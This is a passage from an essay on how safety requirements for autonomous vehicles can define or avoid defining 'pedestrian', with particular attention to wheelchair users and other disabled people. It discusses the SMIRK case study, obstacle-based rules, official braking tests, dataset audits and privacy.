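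A more physical definition might be that anything with legs, a torso, arms and a head is a pedestrian. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) calls the difficulty a "grounding" problem. The rule uses four terms that nobody can specify exactly to define another, since software would also need a definition of a leg. Because the rule gives only a sufficient condition, it would not exclude a person without legs from being a pedestrian, but it would not protect them either.

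In the position paper *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components*, Rahimi (2019) accepted that hard-to-specify concepts such as "pedestrian" could not be fully defined. She proposed extracting a widely accepted description of each concept and using it to find gaps in training data and in the trained model. She and three colleagues later built such a description and tested it.

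In *A multi-level semantic web*, Barzamini, Shahzad and colleagues (2021) started with 1,207 words that people use near "pedestrian" in books, dictionaries and other texts. They kept the 303 most closely related words, then collected 1.3 million tweets that combined "pedestrian" with those words. Software grouped the tweets' vocabulary into 30 topics and extracted simple statements such as "bus hit wheelchair". This produced a network of 78 things and 339 relations between them.

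The network describes how people write about pedestrians, which is only loosely related to what pedestrians look like. Its topics include "disabled person needing help to cross", but also "collapsing bridge" and "criminal gangs on street". A developer could not check a detector's output against it, but it works better as a checklist for datasets. It drew attention to wheelchairs, which were missing from four of the five datasets that Barzamini and colleagues examined.

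They then added 608 images of wheelchair users to a detector's training data and tested it on 106 others. The share of wheelchair users it found rose from 87.2% to 94.3%, and the share of its boxes that were correct rose from 15.3% to 76.4%. Much of that gain may come from how they drew the reference boxes. These enclosed both the person and the chair, but the original detector had learned to outline people, so its box could be marked wrong for leaving out the chair.

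When they gave the person and the chair separate boxes, the gain in the share found largely disappeared. Their results table shows the share falling slightly, from 75.1% to 73.8%, but these figures appear to be swapped with those from a test on a larger set of images. If so, the share rose from 93.5% to 95.7%. The experiment supports adding wheelchair users to the data, as other studies do, but a developer could have thought of them without a million tweets. The harder cases are those that few people write about, such as a wheelchair user who travels backwards.

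Developers can also use partial rules, which state something meant to be true of all pedestrians without defining them. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) gives the example that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet (2.74 metres) tall, so software could discard taller detections as false alarms. SMIRK contains a rule that pedestrians do not fly. The first rule would exclude a 1.8-metre performer on metre-high stilts, and the second could exclude the woman in San Francisco whom a Nissan threw into the path of a Cruise car. Such a rule would do less harm if it only lowered the software's confidence in the label and the car kept tracking the object.

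### Who SMIRK was designed to detect

SMIRK is required to identify pedestrians whatever their size or appearance, but only within its operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it is meant to work. The domain covers rural single-lane roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and never more than one pedestrian. The pedestrian must be upright, and Borg and colleagues state that SMIRK is not designed for people sitting or lying on the road, so wheelchair users are excluded even though they are not mentioned.

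The simulator's catalogue narrowed the population further, to eight suitable figures: three men and three women in casual or office clothes, a boy and a male construction worker. Borg and colleagues trained the detector on three of the adults in ordinary clothes and kept a woman in business dress, the boy and the construction worker for the final test.

SMIRK also had a check for unfamiliar inputs, to stop it from braking for things that are not pedestrians. A network learned to compress and reconstruct images like those in the training data, and the software rejected any detection that the network reconstructed badly. In the final test, the check rejected every simple shape, but the number of images in which SMIRK missed a pedestrian within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927.

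Of the 2,762 extra misses, 2,546 were images of the construction worker, the only male figure in that test. Each figure appeared in about a third of the images, so the software missed him in roughly 9% of the images that showed him within 50 metres, which is above the 7% limit. SMIRK passed because the limit applied to all three figures together, and their combined rate was 3.2%. A system can therefore meet a requirement written for "pedestrians" while failing on one kind of pedestrian, even when the test data includes that kind.

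The bunching requirement allows SMIRK to miss a pedestrian at least twice in no more than 1% of five-image sequences. With the check switched on, it did so in 2.3%. The results table uses a limit of 3%, however, and Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK had met every requirement. In the simulated drives, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, including those with the construction worker, though two pedestrians started too close for it to stop in time. The misses may have occurred mostly in views that those scenarios did not include.

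These problems don't make SMIRK poor work. Outsiders can find them only because Borg and colleagues published the code, data and full argument. They also state the exclusions openly, whereas a company could advertise "pedestrian detection" and leave the posture restriction in an appendix.

SMIRK's rules for objects could also put people in costume at risk. Borg and colleagues required it not to brake for cubes, cones, pyramids, spheres or cylinders on a collision course, because the car was to have other safety systems that might deal with them. Without those systems, the safety of a child dressed in painted boxes would depend on the software recognising the child as a pedestrian.

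### Using human recognition as the standard

A regulator could avoid defining "pedestrian" by requiring the car to recognise anyone a human would. *If a human can see it, so should your system*, a 2022 paper by Hu and colleagues cited in *RBT4DNN* (2025), applies the same idea in its rule that a change to an image, such as blur, should not affect the software's decision if it does not affect a person's.

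To apply this to unusual pedestrians, a tester might show each photograph to a panel for half a second. If 95% of the panel saw a person, the car would have to detect one. This would work well for costumes, which nobody would need to list in advance, because people can usually tell that a dinosaur costume on a pavement at Halloween has somebody inside, even if they have never seen that costume before.

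The standard is weaker where people are bad at recognising pedestrians. At night, a panel might miss a man in dark clothes lying in the road, and the car would then not have to detect him, although its lidar might be able to. Human recognition should therefore set a minimum, with a stricter requirement wherever the sensors can do better.

People's expectations can also be wrong in the same way a model's can. Whittaker and colleagues quote the disability scholar Karen Nakamura, who says that drivers keep hitting wheelchair users whom they do not recognise as human. She adds that the people who label training images may misrecognise them too. A panel of wheelchair users might do better than one drawn from the general public, so the requirement would have to include the choice of panel.

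The car also needs to predict how the people it recognises will move. Almost everyone would recognise a woman sitting in a wheelchair with her back to the road as a person, and most would expect her to move away from the road. A car that matched the panel perfectly could still fail to slow down for her when she was about to push herself backwards into the road.

### Requiring the car not to hit anything

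The remaining approach is to write a safety requirement that does not mention pedestrians. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) argues that a formal specification for a learned component may be impossible to write if the task is to match human judgement. It recommends writing the requirement for the whole system instead. In lecture slides on the same subject, Seshia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says the goal of an emergency brake is to keep a minimum safe distance from any nearby obstacle.

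A regulator could write that "the car shall not hit any obstacle more than 20 centimetres high that its sensors could have detected in time to stop". A tester can measure height, distance and contact without deciding what the obstacle is. The rule would cover someone in an inflatable dinosaur suit, someone in a reclining wheelchair of a kind that no dataset contains, and the child in painted boxes. The developer could still use a pedestrian detector to meet the rule, but a correct label would not count towards compliance if the car hit the person.

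The first difficulty is the height limit, which an adult lying down exceeds by only five centimetres and a toddler lying down may not reach. Lowering it to 10 centimetres would protect more people but also make the car stop for more harmless rubbish. If the regulator allowed exceptions for rubbish, the car would have to recognise it, which brings back the problem of the empty coat.

Borg and colleagues rated needless braking as potentially fatal and noted that a driver could do almost nothing to counteract it. They therefore limited false detections to 0.1% of images. At ten images a second, that would still permit one every 100 seconds while the radar was reporting something ahead. They considered a missed pedestrian easier to control because the driver could still brake, but that reasoning does not apply to a car without a driver. An obstacle rule for such a car would need its own limit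 on needless braking, because a car that stopped constantly could otherwise meet the rule.

Movement is the biggest limitation. A requirement about obstacles already in the lane comes too late for a person who is about to enter it, so the car has to predict which objects might move. Suppose an object beside the road could set off towards the lane at s metres per second without warning. A car travelling at v, with a half-second delay and braking of 7 metres per second squared, can pass at full speed only if the object is at least this far from its path:

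distance = s × (0.5 + v/14)

At 30 mph and s = 1.5, the distance is 2.2 metres. Many lamp posts are closer to the road than that. If a post stood one metre from the car's path and the software could not identify it, the car would have to slow to about 5 mph to pass it.

No city could accept traffic like that, so the software has to distinguish things that may move from things that will not. It therefore still has to put objects into categories, though simpler ones than "pedestrian". Developers could reduce the danger by making the software treat an unfamiliar object as able to move unless there is good evidence that it is fixed, such as a detailed map that shows a lamp post in that spot. The map would not show someone in a dinosaur suit, or a person sitting on the kerb whom the software might otherwise mistake for a bollard, so the software would treat both as able to move.

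The requirement should oblige the car to use the measured velocity of any object already moving, however the software labels it. Uber's software failed to do this for Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. The rule would also need to cover the car's behaviour after an impact, because the Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a woman it no longer registered as an obstacle ahead.

| Person | List of attributes | Human recognition | Obstacle rule |
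|---|---|---|---|
| Child in painted boxes | Only if the list includes such a costume | Yes, if the panel can tell | Yes |
| User of an unfamiliar wheelchair | Probably, if the list includes wheelchairs | Yes | Yes |
| Wheelchair user about to move backwards | Only if the list covers direction of travel | As a person, but her movement may surprise people | Only if the car allows for sudden movement |
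| Adult lying in a dark road | Not under SMIRK's "upright" rule | Often not | Yes, by a small margin |

The obstacle rule covers the most cases, but a regulator can use other rules alongside it. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* suggests that developers can still write an approximate specification for the learned component, because testing it requires some description of what it should do. The list of attributes can never be complete, but testers can use it to choose which people to include in their tests.

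### What official tests contain

Official tests of emergency braking have mostly specified a dummy rather than defined a pedestrian. In 2024 the US road-safety regulator adopted FMVSS 127, a standard that requires new cars and light trucks to brake automatically for pedestrians. Its tests use adult and child mannequins that cross the road, stand in it or walk along it. The standard also tests for needless braking by having the car drive over a steel plate and between two parked vehicles.

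Euro NCAP rates the safety of new cars in Europe. Its protocols that applied until the end of 2025 used an adult and a child pedestrian dummy with moving legs, as well as cyclist and motorcyclist dummies. Under UN Regulation 152, which covers emergency braking in cars, a child dummy crosses the road at 5 km/h. None of these tests includes a wheelchair, walker, cane or person lying down.

Using the same dummy in every test makes results repeatable and lets buyers compare cars. It also gives manufacturers a precise target, so a car may become very good at detecting the dummy without improving as much at detecting people who look different. Adding a seated dummy in a wheelchair would be a small change, and testers could push it across the same track backwards as well as forwards.

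Rules for automated driving are broader but contain little about disabled people outside the car. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves on motorways and similar roads. It requires them to avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at no more than 5 km/h. Someone who pushes a wheelchair at 1.5 metres per second (5.4 km/h) is moving slightly faster than the limit in that specific requirement.

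The EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019, which also applies to automated vehicles, defines vulnerable road users as non-motorised road users, including pedestrians and cyclists, plus people on powered two-wheelers. Read literally, this definition excludes people in powered wheelchairs, which have motors and usually four or more wheels. A court or regulator would probably treat them as pedestrians, but a developer who turned the definition into software might not.

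Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles under which automated vehicles would be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A careful driver would give way to someone in a wheelchair, so the principle covers wheelchair users in theory. The Act also requires authorities that grant permits for automated passenger services to consider what they might learn about serving older or disabled passengers, but this would not help a wheelchair user crossing in front of the vehicle.

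*Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Shahbeigi, 2025), a survey of research, warns that traditional ways of writing safety requirements may not work well for machine learning. This problem partly explains the gaps in these rules, but testers can add a wheelchair to a test track without solving it.

### Representative data and outside audits

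Moura, whose 2022 brief for the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund retold Treviranus's test, proposes changes to the data, the testing and the way companies develop automated vehicles. Datasets should include people with many disabilities and of different ages, genders and ethnic backgrounds. Developers should think carefully before deleting outliers, because standards for clean data routinely exclude disabled people.

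*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* argues that the dataset acts as part of the specification. If so, a dataset without wheelchair users is an error in the requirement itself, which an auditor could find before anyone trained a model. Moura wants outside experts and disabled people to audit datasets together, with public results. Disabled people, including those without technical credentials, should also help to design the vehicles from the beginning. They would have more influence in these roles than as test subjects, because an auditor can ask why a test is missing.

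Someone who uses a wheelchair every day will also know of situations that an engineer may overlook. Moura points out that wheelchair users often have to travel in the road because the pavement has no dropped kerb or the city has cleared snow only from the street. A test in which every wheelchair user waits at a kerb and crosses at a right angle would not cover this. Moura also calls for crash dummies that represent disabled people. Tests with these dummies would show how badly an impact injures disabled people, as well as whether the car stops.

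The brief rejects letting people challenge a car's decisions afterwards, as they might challenge an automated loan decision, because the car would already have hit them. That is a good argument for testing cars before they go on the road. Moura's demand that companies publish their algorithms is harder to justify on safety grounds alone, because an auditor can learn more from a car's behaviour and logs in a well-designed test than from millions of numerical weights.

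### Can categories represent disabled people?

Whittaker and colleagues object to treating disability as one more category in a dataset. Disability covers a vast range of conditions, many of which are invisible and some of which come and go within a day. They argue that expanding a dataset's categories will not ensure that it represents disabled people, and may require more surveillance. They also see disability partly as a product of people's surroundings, which a label attached to a person cannot record. Moura's missing dropped kerb, for example, puts a wheelchair user in the road however the detector classifies them.

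Moura shares some of these worries but argues that without data that identifies disabled people, it is difficult or even impossible to find out whether a system treats them worse. The nuScenes detection test, which dropped the wheelchair label, illustrates this.

Both arguments are right, but about different labels. A car needs to detect a person and predict their movement, but it does not need to know whether they are disabled. A tester can therefore label what is visible: a wheelchair, a cane, which way someone faces, which way they travel and how fast. These labels require no diagnosis, and would also apply to a person with a broken leg or a nurse moving an empty wheelchair.

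Invisible conditions can still affect how people cross. Someone with asthma may stop halfway to catch their breath. A test in which a pedestrian stops halfway would cover this person and anyone who stops for another reason, whereas a label for asthma would not help the car. The objection is a good reason to define some tests by behaviour, but it does not show that labels are useless. If a tester refused to label wheelchairs because the category was imperfect, nobody could tell whether cars were missing the people who use them.

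A label for wheelchairs would still not reveal a failure to recognise the one user who travels backwards. Testers can add a label for her direction of travel once they know about her, but they can't label people they haven't thought of. Involving disabled people as auditors, as Moura proposes, would help testers learn about them.

### The privacy cost

Collecting these examples exposes people who already face more surveillance than most. Moura warns that data about disability can lead to discrimination, and that disabled people can often be re-identified in supposedly anonymous data. Blurring faces helps less when something else about a person is distinctive. If only one woman in a neighbourhood pushes her wheelchair backwards, anyone who knows her could recognise her in a blurred video, and its time and place would reveal where she had been.

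Annotators can also cause harm by guessing. A person in a wheelchair may have a permanent disability, a sprained ankle or neither, so an annotator who labels them "disabled" records a medical claim that nobody has checked. Recording only the wheelchair avoids this. Moura also wants people to know what information about them an algorithm might use, and says that those who share less should not come to harm or be blamed for the system's decisions. By this standard, a car must be safe around pedestrians who never agreed to appear in its training data.

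Artificial images would avoid most of the privacy problem, but Moura opposes using them as a substitute for better real data. Zhang and colleagues' results with simulated wheelchair users support that caution.

Paying volunteers to be filmed on a closed road is a better compromise for testing. They can consent, see the recordings and ask for them to be deleted, and the developer does not have to search street footage for disabled strangers. The number of volunteers needed is manageable for common mobility aids. If a system detected all of about 300 different wheelchair users, that would show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of people like them.

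A developer may never find 300 people who travel backwards in their wheelchairs, but three or four volunteers could each cross many times, in different light and at different speeds. These crossings would show whether the car can handle those volunteers and would expose a fault like the one Treviranus described, but they could not establish a miss rate for everyone who moves the same way.
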